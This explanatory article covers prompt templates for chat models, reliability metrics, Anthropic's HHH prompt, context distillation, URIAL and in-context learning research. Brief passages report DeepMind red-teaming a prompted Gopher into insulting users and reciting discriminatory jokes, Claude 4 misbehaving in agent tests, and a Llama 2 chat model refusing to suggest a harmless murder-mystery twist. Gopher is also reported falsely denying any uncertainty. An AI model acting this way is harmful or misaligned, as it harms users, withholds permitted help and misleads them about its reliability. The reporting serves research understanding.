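# Structured prompt templates for chat models and how reliably they shape outputs

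## What a prompt template is and how it acts on a chat model

A structured prompt template is reusable text that a person or program gives to a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude. Its fixed sections set out a role, background, a task, rules and the layout of the answer, and its slots hold the details that change with each use. Much commercial software uses these templates. The customer types a few words into a box, the program puts them in a slot, and the model receives a page of instructions that the customer never sees. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, collected 2,163 templates from open-source applications, including tools from Uber and Microsoft. One template in the paper gives the model the role of a music recommendation system, requires a reply in JSON (a data format that other programs can read) and has a single slot for what the listener wants.

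A template changes the text that the model continues but not the model itself. This can change the answer greatly or make no measurable difference.

### From prompt to answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. In a worked example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a standard textbook, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, until the network produces a token that marks the end. For an answer of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, the probability of the whole is a product:

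p(output | prompt) = p(w₁ | prompt) × p(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | prompt, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Every factor is conditioned on the prompt, so a sentence at the top of a template can still affect the last word of a long answer. Each factor also depends on the network's weights, the billions of numbers learned during training, which stay the same whatever the prompt.

Because the software draws tokens at random, the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. The network computes a raw score for each token, and the software divides the scores by the temperature, then turns them into probabilities with a function called softmax. Using the scores from the same example, Jurafsky and Martin show the probability of "all" rising from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. If someone compares two prompts using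 one answer from each, any difference may therefore be due to chance.

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text, which makes it a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since many documents contain lists of questions. The writer therefore has to arrange the prompt so that the desired answer is a likely continuation. For this reason, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) put the instruction after the input in their simplest templates, as in "{input} ; translate to French:". If the instruction comes first and a hotel guest's complaint follows it, the model may just extend the complaint in English.

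Instruction tuning removes most of this difficulty. Developers train a base model further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses, adjusting its weights to make each response more probable given its instruction. They usually then train it on preferences, raising the probability of answers that people or other models preferred over alternatives. The resulting chat model follows instructions and answers in conversation. It also follows instructions that were not in the training set, which is why a template written in ordinary imperative sentences works at all.

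Chat models also distinguish between sources of text. The system prompt is text that a developer or operator places before the conversation, and training leads the model to treat it as standing instructions. In Lambert's example, the system prompt tells the model to be a friendly chatbot that responds in the style of a pirate, and the user then asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model receives both messages as one string, with markers that open and close each message. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's message, and the model continues from there.

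These markers are the chat markup. Programmers call the code that inserts them a "chat template", which is easily confused with a prompt template but contains no advice about the task. Different model families use entirely different tokens for the same role, so *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records the markers of each model it tests. A prompt template is the wording that goes inside the markup, in the system or user message.

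How much a line in a template affects the output depends on the model's training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company trained these two open-weight models to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages, when instructions conflict. OpenAI also trained them to reason at greater or lesser length according to a line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low". On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the larger model solved 50.4% of the problems without tools at the low setting and 92.5% at the high one. Most lines in most templates have no such specific training, so their effect depends on what the model learned about instructions in general.

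### A template and its parts

Google Cloud, the company's business for renting out computing and models, publishes a sample template in its documentation. It starts with an objective and persona, goes on to instructions, and then offers optional sections for constraints, context, output format, worked examples and a recap. Here is a shorter one on the same pattern, for planning dinners:

```
ROLE: You are {role}.
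CONTEXT: {household, food in the kitchen, allergies}
TASK: Plan dinners for {days}.
RULES: {limits on ingredients, time and cost}
OUTPUT FORMAT: One line per day: day, dish, minutes. No other text.
```

The table shows the same template with its slots filled for one family, and the purpose of each part.

| Part | Filled in | What it is meant to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role | You are a home cook who plans meals for busy families. | Set the point of view, vocabulary and level |
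| Context | Two adults and a child of six with a peanut allergy. Minced beef, eggs, spinach and half a cabbage in the fridge. | Supply facts the model could not otherwise have |
| Task | Plan dinners for Monday to Thursday. | State what to produce |
| Rules | Use the beef by Tuesday. No dish over 30 minutes. No peanuts. | Rule out answers that would fit the task but not the family |
| Output format | One line per day: day, dish, minutes. No other text. | Make the answer easy to read, or easy for a program to process |

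The first row is the role line, or persona, which assigns the model an identity. Many templates also include few-shot examples, which are worked pairs of input and output. Here, an example might pair last week's fridge contents with last week's plan.

The names of the parts are not standard. Mao and colleagues compared four published schemes and found "Profile", "Capacity and Role" and "Persona" for what is plainly the same thing. They merged the lot into seven parts: role, directive, workflow, context, examples, output format or style, and constraints. Practitioners also pass around named recipes, such as CRISPE and CO-STAR, for combining them. Even "context" causes trouble, and *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, discourages the word because it already has too many other meanings in the field. (In the textbook example above, it means all the text so far.)

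The right-hand column of the table lists what each part is meant to do, but a vendor's guide is not evidence that the part does it. Google Cloud writes that there is no right or wrong way to design a prompt and recommends rigorous testing. Its advice has also changed with the models. According to its checklist, warning a model that a wrong answer will have terrible consequences sometimes helped with the first generation of models, but it no longer helps and often does harm.

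### Information, intent and form

A filled template can change the information the model has, its guess about what the writer wants, and the form of the answer. A single sentence in the template may change more than one of these, but an experiment on one is weak evidence about the others.

Information is the simplest case. The model can't learn about the child's allergy from training, so if the context section leaves it out, the model can only avoid peanuts by chance.

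The model's guess about what is wanted is harder to observe. "Plan some dinners" could come from a student, a restaurant or a hospital kitchen, and each would need a different answer. The role line in the example contains no facts about food, so if it helps, it does so by making the model more likely to give a home-cooking answer. If the model would have assumed home cooking anyway, the line adds little. Early models often guessed wrong. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", one produced "The small dog crossed the road." The request contained everything the task needed, but the model continued it as a different kind of text.

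The form of an output includes its length, order, headings, tone and data format. A model can give the same four dinners in four short lines or in a chatty page. A person may not mind much which they get, but a program that needs one line per day will fail on the chatty page.

Few-shot examples show why it helps to distinguish the information a template supplies from its other effects. Jurafsky and Martin, reviewing earlier experiments, report that examples with incorrect answers can still improve results. They conclude that examples help mainly by demonstrating the task and the output format, and that adding more brings diminishing returns.

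There are other ways to divide up a prompt. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) groups instructions beyond the core task into output-format constraints, persona constraints and urgency framing, which means mentioning high stakes or time pressure. *Beyond Prompt Content* (2025) separates content-based from format-based components and counts the requested output format as content. This makes sense because the answer's layout is separate from the prompt's. For example, a writer can ask for JSON in a prompt written as a plain paragraph.

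### Prompting, fine-tuning and editing activations

There are two other common ways to change what a finished model does. One is fine-tuning, which trains the model further. This changes the weights, so the effects carry over to every later conversation and can appear on prompts nobody anticipated. Instruction tuning is one kind of fine-tuning.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes between the prompt and the next-token probabilities. A researcher can edit them by adding a chosen list of numbers at some layer during the computation. This changes neither the weights nor the prompt, but it requires access to the network's internals, which the makers of closed models do not give their users.

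A prompt also changes the model's activations, but only as any input text does. The effect ends with the conversation, so the next conversation needs the template again. When examples or instructions in a prompt change how a model handles a task without changing its weights, this is usually called in-context learning. Researchers disagree about whether "learning" is the right word.

A template doesn't change the model's weights, so an operator can replace a bad one in a minute and the model is the same as before. For the same reason, the template has to shape each answer anew, and the user's messages and the habits the model learned in training can work against it.

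### How researchers measure reliability

When questions have known answers, a researcher can compare the accuracy of two prompts by running both on the same set and counting the correct answers. MMLU, a widely used set, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Scores vary by chance. On 100 questions, a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a three-point gap between two prompts is little evidence that one is better. The questions may also have leaked into the training data, which raises the score without any gain in ability. Templates can affect the scoring itself, because a program has to find the answer in the model's text before marking it. In one multilingual test, OpenAI's software removed formatting and searched for translations of the word "Answer". If a template changes the form of a reply so that such a program misses a correct answer, the measured accuracy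 falls.

**Adherence** is the share of a prompt's instructions that an output satisfies. It is easiest to measure when software can check the rules. One test prompt that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce requires an essay on aluminium cans of more than 30 sentences, containing the words "waste", "material" and "meal". Checking these rules doesn't test whether the essay is true, so a nonsensical essay passes if it is long enough and contains the three words. In the dinner plan, a search for the word "peanut" would fail to flag a satay, whose sauce is made of peanuts.

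Measured adherence also depends on whether you count individual rules or whole answers. If a model follows each of ten rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, average adherence is 95%, but only about 60% of its answers (0.95¹⁰) follow all ten. Mao and colleagues found a similar effect when they checked a model's labelling of template parts against human judgement. The model got 86% of the individual labels right, but the full set right for only 66% of the templates. For a program that breaks on a single violation, the relevant figure is the share of answers that follow every rule.

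Many tasks have no single correct answer, and human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model judge. This is a language model that scores other models' outputs one at a time or chooses the better of two. A judge needs its own prompt, and good practice is to compare its judgments with those of human experts on a sample. It may still reward length or polish over substance, and a developer who rewrites a template until the judge's score rises may end up with a template fitted to the judge's preferences.

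Scores can also cluster at the top of the scale. If a judge marks answers from 1 to 10 and gives nearly all of them a 9 or a 10 under a one-sentence request, a full template has almost no room to score higher. A tiny difference could then mean that the template adds nothing or that the scale is too limited to measure what it adds. Accuracy scores have the same problem. With tools, the smaller of OpenAI's two models scored 98.7% on the 2025 AIME and the larger scored 97.9%, which makes them look about equal. On GPQA, a harder set of science questions, the larger model led by 80.1% to 71.5% without tools. Asking a judge to choose between two answers avoids the clustering, but the choice alone does not show how much better the winner was.

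Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results change when a prompt is reworded or laid out differently but keeps its meaning. To measure it, a researcher writes several versions of a prompt, scores each on the same questions, and reports the gap between the best and worst scores or the standard deviation. The result depends on which versions the researcher chose to write. Each version also needs repeated runs, because variation from random sampling can otherwise be mistaken for an effect of wording. A model that gives the same wrong answers to every version has a spread of zero, so a small spread doesn't show that the answers are good.

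Most tests of each kind stop after one reply, so they cannot detect drift, the weakening of a prompt's effect as a conversation grows longer. Detecting drift requires scoring the same instructions again many turns later.

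## A written conversation that made a base model behave as an assistant

Before ChatGPT, researchers who wanted a conversational assistant mostly had base models to work with, and a base model has no settled way of answering. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tried to make a base model answer as an assistant by prompting it with a long written conversation, and measured how helpful, honest and harmless it became. Any assistant-like behaviour had to come from the prompt and from what the model had learned from ordinary text.

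### Fourteen dialogues

The prompt is about 4,600 words long. The GitHub user jareddk posted the whole text in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. (HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless.) The prompt opens with a paragraph describing an AI assistant that is polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable", and that doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful. Fourteen complete dialogues follow, with each speaker's lines labelled "Human" or "Assistant". A new user's message goes at the end, after the same "Human" label.

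The opening paragraph introduces a series of dialogues between various people and an AI assistant, without giving the model any orders. The most likely continuation is therefore another dialogue of the same kind.

The topics include salt in pasta water, a physics abstract, nested dictionaries in Python and a friend's parenting. Many of the dialogues demonstrate a trait that the opening paragraph only names. When the human asks about the June 1996 election in Bangladesh, the assistant suggests Wikipedia because its memory is hazy. It offers a guess only after the human mentions having no internet access, and asks them to double-check it. It recites a poem by Yeats, then admits it may have misremembered it. It declines to say whether women should be housewives, but when pressed it gives the United Nations' position on women's rights. In another dialogue, the assistant fails to correct a human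 who credits Thomas Jefferson with most of the US Constitution, which he did not write.

### Gains and costs by model size

Askell and colleagues tried the prompt on models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (network weights). Their main test had about two hundred requests, each with a better and a worse answer. They counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to the better answer. The prompt raised scores, with larger gains in larger models. It also helped larger models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. People who chatted with the prompted assistant preferred the larger versions.

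The researchers wrote both answers in the main test, so a model could score well by recognising a good answer that it would never have produced. The toxicity test used the model's own text instead. Larger base models tend to continue toxic passages with more toxic text than smaller ones do, but with the prompt, toxicity no longer increased with model size.

The prompt's main drawback was its length. These models could read 8,192 tokens at once, and the prompt left about 1,500 of them, or roughly 1,000 words, for the user's entire conversation. The prompt also made models somewhat less capable, mostly small ones. Small code-writing models solved fewer programming problems when fourteen unrelated dialogues came first, while the largest did little or no worse. The prompt also slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

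### Context distillation

The team moved the prompt's effect into the weights to free the space the prompt took up. Fine-tuning the model on the fourteen dialogues would have taught it to reproduce them, including the exchange about pasta, when the aim was for it to answer new questions in the same manner. Suppose the prompt is a list of numbers counting up from 1. A model given the list as a prompt will continue with the next number, whereas a model trained on the list learns to produce the list itself, so it starts again at 1.

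Context distillation instead trains a model to behave without the prompt as it behaved with it:

1. Take a text X, such as a user's question, and put the prompt C in front of it.
2. Run the original model on both, and record the probabilities it gives for the next token at each position in X.
3. Run a copy of the model on X alone and record its probabilities at the same positions.
4. Adjust the copy's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the recorded ones, and repeat with many other texts.

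The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here p₀ is the original model, whose weights stay fixed, and p_θ is the copy with adjustable weights θ. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At one position it is the sum, over all possible next tokens w, of p₀(w) × ln(p₀(w) / p_θ(w)). Suppose the prompted model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.7 and "The" a probability of 0.3, while the copy gives them 0.2 and 0.8. This position adds 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8), or about 0.58, to the loss. It adds nothing once the copy gives the same probabilities as the prompted model.

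The method needs no human-written answers, because the prompted model supplies the targets. It therefore can't correct the prompted model's mistakes, and the distilled model learns them along with the assistant behavior. The distilled models came close to the prompted ones on the team's tests and had the whole context window free, but changing the assistant's character required retraining.

Anthropic used such models as a step towards further training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the company collected people's preferences between answers and trained models on them, and it compares the results with context-distilled models.

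### DeepMind's prompt for Gopher

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried the same idea in the same month with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter base model. When researchers gave Gopher only the question "What am I thinking?", it produced a first-person story about waking at night, something like a blog post about the Golden Globes, and a string of further questions. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers fixed this with a prompt that described Gopher's role, told it to be respectful, polite and inclusive, and began a conversation between Gopher and a fictional user.

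The researchers also fine-tuned Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue from the web and asked people to compare its replies with the original model's. Preferences split evenly across 1,400 ratings. Both versions were given the dialogue prompt, so the result shows that this training added nothing noticeable on top of the prompt, which isn't strong evidence that a prompt can replace training. The training data also consisted of people talking to each other online, with no preferred answers to learn from.

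Toxicity in Anthropic's models rose with model size when they had no prompt, but tended to fall slightly with size when they had the prompt, except on the most toxic inputs.

The prompt did much less for accuracy. In one conversation, Gopher named Naomi Osaka as the winner of the 2021 women's US Open, gave e^(iπ) + 1 as 2 when it is 0, and then answered "No" when the user asked whether it was uncertain about any of its answers. Emma Raducanu won that tournament in September 2021, after DeepMind had trained Gopher in November and December 2020, so the training data could not have included the result. An honest assistant would have said it did not have that information.

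### URIAL and its three examples

Two years later Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, argued that a much shorter prompt could rival the training of chat models. They first measured what that training changes. They had a chat model write an answer, then checked at each token what the corresponding base model would have chosen after the same preceding words. With Llama 2, an open-weight family from Meta, the chat model's token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Most of the larger differences were in stylistic or cautionary words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and were concentrated near the start of the answer.

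Lin and colleagues took this as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a base model already has the knowledge and training mainly teaches it the style of an assistant. But the percentages understate the change, because at every position the base model was continuing text that the chat model had written. One early "sorry" can turn an answer into a refusal, and the base model's predictions will then readily match the rest of the chat model's text.

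Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, contains a short set of rules and three worked examples. In the examples, the assistant answers a question about renewable energy, advises a detective on questioning a suspect lawfully, and declines to help someone torture a friend who stole money. The two longer answers open with a greeting, followed by a numbered list, because Lin and colleagues had noticed that people like this style in ChatGPT's answers.

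They tested URIAL on 1,000 instructions and had OpenAI's models rate the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. Averaged over the six qualities, the base version of Llama 2 70B scored 3.33 when given only the request and 4.74 with URIAL, while Meta's chat version scored 4.67. The base version of Mistral-7B, a small model from the French company Mistral, scored 4.63 with URIAL, and its chat version scored 4.44. For the smallest Llama 2, the chat version scored 4.47 and the base version with URIAL scored 4.33.

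The style of the examples accounted for much of this. With plain question-and-answer examples, the smallest Llama 2 scored only 3.18. Its answers averaged 87 words, against 200 with URIAL, so the scores may reflect length as well as quality. Scores were also close to the top of the scale, with GPT-4 at 4.8.

Training a model for chat can also make its answers worse, which gave the prompt an advantage. Mistral's chat version denied that Facebook had changed its name, while the base model with URIAL correctly answered that it had. Llama 2's chat version refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

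### The reply from Zhao and colleagues

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the comparison on more models. They used MT-Bench, in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 scores both replies out of 10. OpenAI gave them access to the base version of GPT-4, which the public cannot use.

| Model | Base with URIAL: first reply | Base with URIAL: second reply | Chat version: first reply | Chat version: second reply |
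| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

The URIAL prompt beat the chat version only on the first reply, and only for Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, both of which had been in the original study. In the two 70B rows, the score with URIAL barely changed from Llama 2 to Llama 3, while the chat version's first-reply score rose by about 1.6 points. This suggests that the prompt lost on the newer model because Meta had become better at training chat models.

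The second replies were much worse. Lin and colleagues had reported that URIAL could handle longer conversations, but they based this on a case study. URIAL's three examples each stop after one answer, and Zhao and colleagues suspected that this made the later replies worse. When they extended the examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's second-reply score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the chat version's 7.73. Anthropic's prompt had multi-turn dialogues from the start, and in the one about parenting the human speaks fifteen times.

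Some of URIAL's apparent success came from the sampling settings. Lin and colleagues used temperature 0 and a penalty on repeated words. With those settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first replies, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. At higher temperatures the base model did much worse, while the chat version scored about the same at every setting.

Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of the prompt mattered. Removing the written rules made no clear difference. Mistral's score fell only from 6.99 to 6.94 when they deleted the questions and kept the answers, but it fell to 5.04 when they paired each question with another question's answer. The model seems to have picked up a manner of answering from the examples, though there is a wider dispute about why examples work at all.

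Adding examples to the prompt raised first-reply scores until they levelled off at 10 to 30 examples. The team then fine-tuned the same base models on the same kind of data. With up to about 50 examples, fine-tuning and prompting did equally well on Mistral's first replies. On Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt. On second replies, fine-tuning scored higher than prompting on both models, although its training examples were also single-turn.

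### Newer base models

*In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) repeated the URIAL test on Llama 3 models and on EuroLLM, a family built for European languages. On English questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 3.85 with URIAL and 4.62 in its chat version across the five quality scores other than safety. EuroLLM 9B's averages were almost equal, at 4.27 and 4.29. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest, but did not test, that the models differ because Meta trained its chat models on preferences as well as on example answers, and EuroLLM's developers did not. If they are right, a prompt can roughly replace training on example answers, but not training on preferences.

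Small models gained less from the prompt. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.70 with URIAL, against 4.20 for its chat version, and 13.4% of its answers were unusable because they never ended or contained stray code. In Basque, a language with little training data, an adapted Llama model scored 3.99 with the prompt and 4.57 in its chat version, and the gap was widest in depth.

*RIDE* (2025) reports that better-chosen examples put a base model ahead of its chat version on three datasets. The model was Mistral-7B v0.1, one of the two that had already outperformed their tuned versions with URIAL.

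Newer base models also make the test harder to interpret. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent ones, such as Llama and Mistral, may have trained on text written by other language models. A base model trained on thousands of ChatGPT's answers may need only a hint to imitate them, so a short prompt that works on it may deserve less credit than it would have in 2021. Some of a chat model's abilities still come only from later training. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a small Qwen3 base model from Alibaba produced gibberish when the prompt contained chat markup, which is one reason to use plain labels such as "Human".

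*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a related effect in mathematics, using cues of a few tokens that begin the model's answer. Starting with "Alright," raised one Qwen3 base model's score on a set of maths problems from 52.3% to 83.0%. A cue added only 1.6 points to the score of the chat model Olmo Instruct. These tests measured reasoning rather than character, but here too a little text brought out an ability that the base model already had.

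### What still needed training

With a large enough base model, a prompt alone could produce most of an assistant's manner in a single reply to an ordinary question. It could also get the model to refuse openly harmful requests. On the safety questions in Lin and colleagues' test, Llama 2 70B scored 1.50 with a bare request and 4.96 with URIAL, while the chat version scored 5.00.

These refusals could be overcome with deliberate effort. Researchers at DeepMind used Gopher to generate hostile questions for the prompted version of the same model, which then recited discriminatory jokes and insulted the user. According to *Scaling Language Models*, it sometimes mentioned the rule it was about to break, opening one reply with "[Ignoring your request to not discuss political, social, and religious issues.]". DeepMind's researchers described Anthropic's prompted assistant similarly, as "interesting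 but non-robust".

Like depth, good second replies and steady behaviour at different sampling settings depended mostly on training. Lin and colleagues expected training to remain necessary for coding, mathematics and agents (models that act through software tools), and did not recommend replacing it in every case.

Training an assistant's character in chat was not enough for agents either. Anthropic later examined why Claude 4 had misbehaved in tests where it worked as an agent. Nearly all of the model's training to be helpful, honest and harmless had used chats without tool use. The company concluded that this gap was largely responsible, and that in those tests the model had fallen back on what it learned in pretraining, the stage that produces a base model.

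## The claim that a prompt teaches the model

A written conversation can make a base model behave as an assistant, but this doesn't settle whether a prompt can teach a model something new. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, and described few-shot prompting as meta-learning, which means learning from many tasks how to pick up a new one quickly. In the paper's description, meta-learning has an outer loop and an inner loop. The outer loop is pretraining, in which the weights change as the model is trained on huge amounts of text, some of it containing small tasks repeated several times in a row, such as a list of sums. The inner loop is in-context learning, in which the model adapts to the task in a single prompt.

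On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Adding examples often raised scores more for larger models, and Brown and colleagues suggested that these models might be better meta-learners.

A higher score doesn't show what the model got from the examples. On a strong reading of "in-context learning", the model acquires a new skill from the prompt. On a weak reading, the model already had the skill from pretraining, and the prompt only helps it select it. TriviaQA fits the weak reading better, since examples about other facts can't supply the fact needed to answer the next question. Brown and colleagues wrote in a footnote that their terms covered both possibilities.

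The difference matters to anyone writing a template for a task the model does badly. If the weak reading is right, examples will help only when the model learned something close to the task in training.

### Examples with random labels

If a model learns a task from its examples, wrong examples should make it perform worse. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), using 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions and six models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3. A typical prompt had 16 examples, each an input with its label, such as a film review followed by "positive" or "negative". The researchers compared the models' performance with correct labels, with labels drawn at random from the allowed set, and with no examples.

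Prompts with correctly labeled examples usually scored well above prompts with no examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones kept most of that gain, lowering scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In three of four further tests, examples with only wrong labels kept 92% to 100% of the gain. In the fourth, classification with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, wrong labels lowered scores by nearly 10 points, but the scores were still higher than with no examples.

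Other parts of the examples mattered more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the input in the usual way. Giving only the inputs or only the labels worked about as badly as giving no examples, or worse. The models seem to have used the examples mainly to identify the kind of text, the possible answers and the layout, and relied on what they already knew about sentiment or logic.

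Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning means picking up the match between inputs and labels, but did if it includes adapting to the inputs, labels and format. Random labels also lowered some scores far more than average. With GPT-J, the drop was nearly 14 points on a set of financial news phrases.

They expected the result to hold for open-ended answers too, but did not test it. A later experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests otherwise, since pairing questions with the wrong answers clearly lowered Mistral's score. However, this is a harsher change than using random labels, because a random label is at least a possible answer to the question.

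### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Most templates rely on instructions more than on examples. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some asked the right question, such as "Are we justified in saying that" followed by the second sentence. Others asked a misleading one, such as whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant templates put an unrelated remark between the two sentences, such as one about overboiling bonito flakes, and null templates added no words.

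In the tests with examples, irrelevant templates worked as well as proper instructions for every model. Misleading ones gave mixed results, and null ones were usually far worse. With 16 examples, GPT-3 showed no practical difference between proper, misleading and irrelevant templates.

For the other models, these tests are weak evidence about prompting, because Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned those models on the examples, and a model can learn the task from examples whatever the template asks. The tests without examples avoid this problem. They used T0, a family of models that a team including Webson had trained on dozens of datasets written up as instructions. The most broadly trained version, T0++, scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with the question "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model judging grammar would have answered yes every time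 and scored 52.7%.

On average, however, T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other kind of template. The smallest T0 model did not, which suggests that the meaning of a template can matter more when a model is larger and has had broader instruction training. All these models predate ChatGPT, and current chat models have had far more instruction training. Webson and Pavlick's results therefore show that a model can succeed without following its instructions, but not how often this happens with today's models.

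### Larger models and unfamiliar labels

Random labels remove information from a prompt without pointing to a different answer. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), researchers at Google instead reversed the labels, so that every good review in the prompt was labelled "negative" and every bad one "positive". A model that relies on its pretraining will still call the next good review positive, while one that follows the examples will call it negative. The researchers marked the answers against the true labels, so a model that always followed the examples would score 0%.

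When the examples had correct labels, text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, averaged 90.3% accuracy. With every label reversed, its accuracy fell to 22.5%, so it was mostly following the examples. Small models' scores changed little. Even the largest GPT-3 fell only to about chance, which may be one reason Min and colleagues had found so little effect of labels.

The Google researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so the models could learn what each word meant only from how inputs and labels were paired. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. On a set of questions like Webson and Pavlick's, Google's PaLM model scored around chance at 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion.

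Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar" but more resistant to reversed labels. With reversed labels, the tuned models' accuracy never fell below chance, while untuned PaLM's fell as low as 31%. Not every kind of tuning produces this resistance, since OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, and it followed reversed labels readily. PaLM's resistance still suggests a risk in templates that give a familiar word an unusual meaning. If a company wants "urgent" to cover only billing problems, a made-up code may work better.

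In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), Pan, Gao and colleagues measured task recognition and task learning separately on 16 datasets. They tested recognition with random labels, which give no useful pairing, and learning with arbitrary numbers as labels. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples, but larger models and more examples brought little improvement. With numbers, scores rose with both model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and a 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with numbers as with ordinary labels.

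Later research supports the view that models use the labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models usually did significantly worse when the examples' labels were reversed. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, and that in-context performance tends to be worse when the competition is stronger.

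These results rule out the simplest weak reading, in which the pairings in the examples make no difference. They don't show that a model can acquire a whole skill from a prompt. A model that learns to answer "foo" for bad reviews could already tell good reviews from bad, and has learned only a new label. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their "task learning" might be an advanced form of recognition. The Google researchers' hardest test is better evidence for the strong reading, because large models classified inputs by a linear rule that they could infer only from the examples. That exact rule is unlikely to have appeared in their training data.

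### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) puts the weak reading in mathematical form. It assumes that each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which affects what is likely to come next. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it does the same with the examples in a prompt. In the paper's example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

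The model's prediction is an average over the possible concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Suppose only two concepts are possible. In one, a person's name is followed by their nationality, and in the other, by their occupation. Before the model sees any examples, the nationality concept has a probability of 0.1 and the occupation concept 0.9. These are their prior probabilities. If each example is four times as likely under the nationality concept, then by Bayes' rule each example multiplies the odds of nationality by four. The last column assumes that "Polish" has a probability of 0.8 under the nationality concept and 0.1 under the occupation concept.

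| Examples | Odds of nationality against occupation | Probability of nationality | Probability of "Polish" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

The correct answer becomes about four times as likely, although the model has learned nothing new about Marie Curie. The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 stay the same, and only their weights change.

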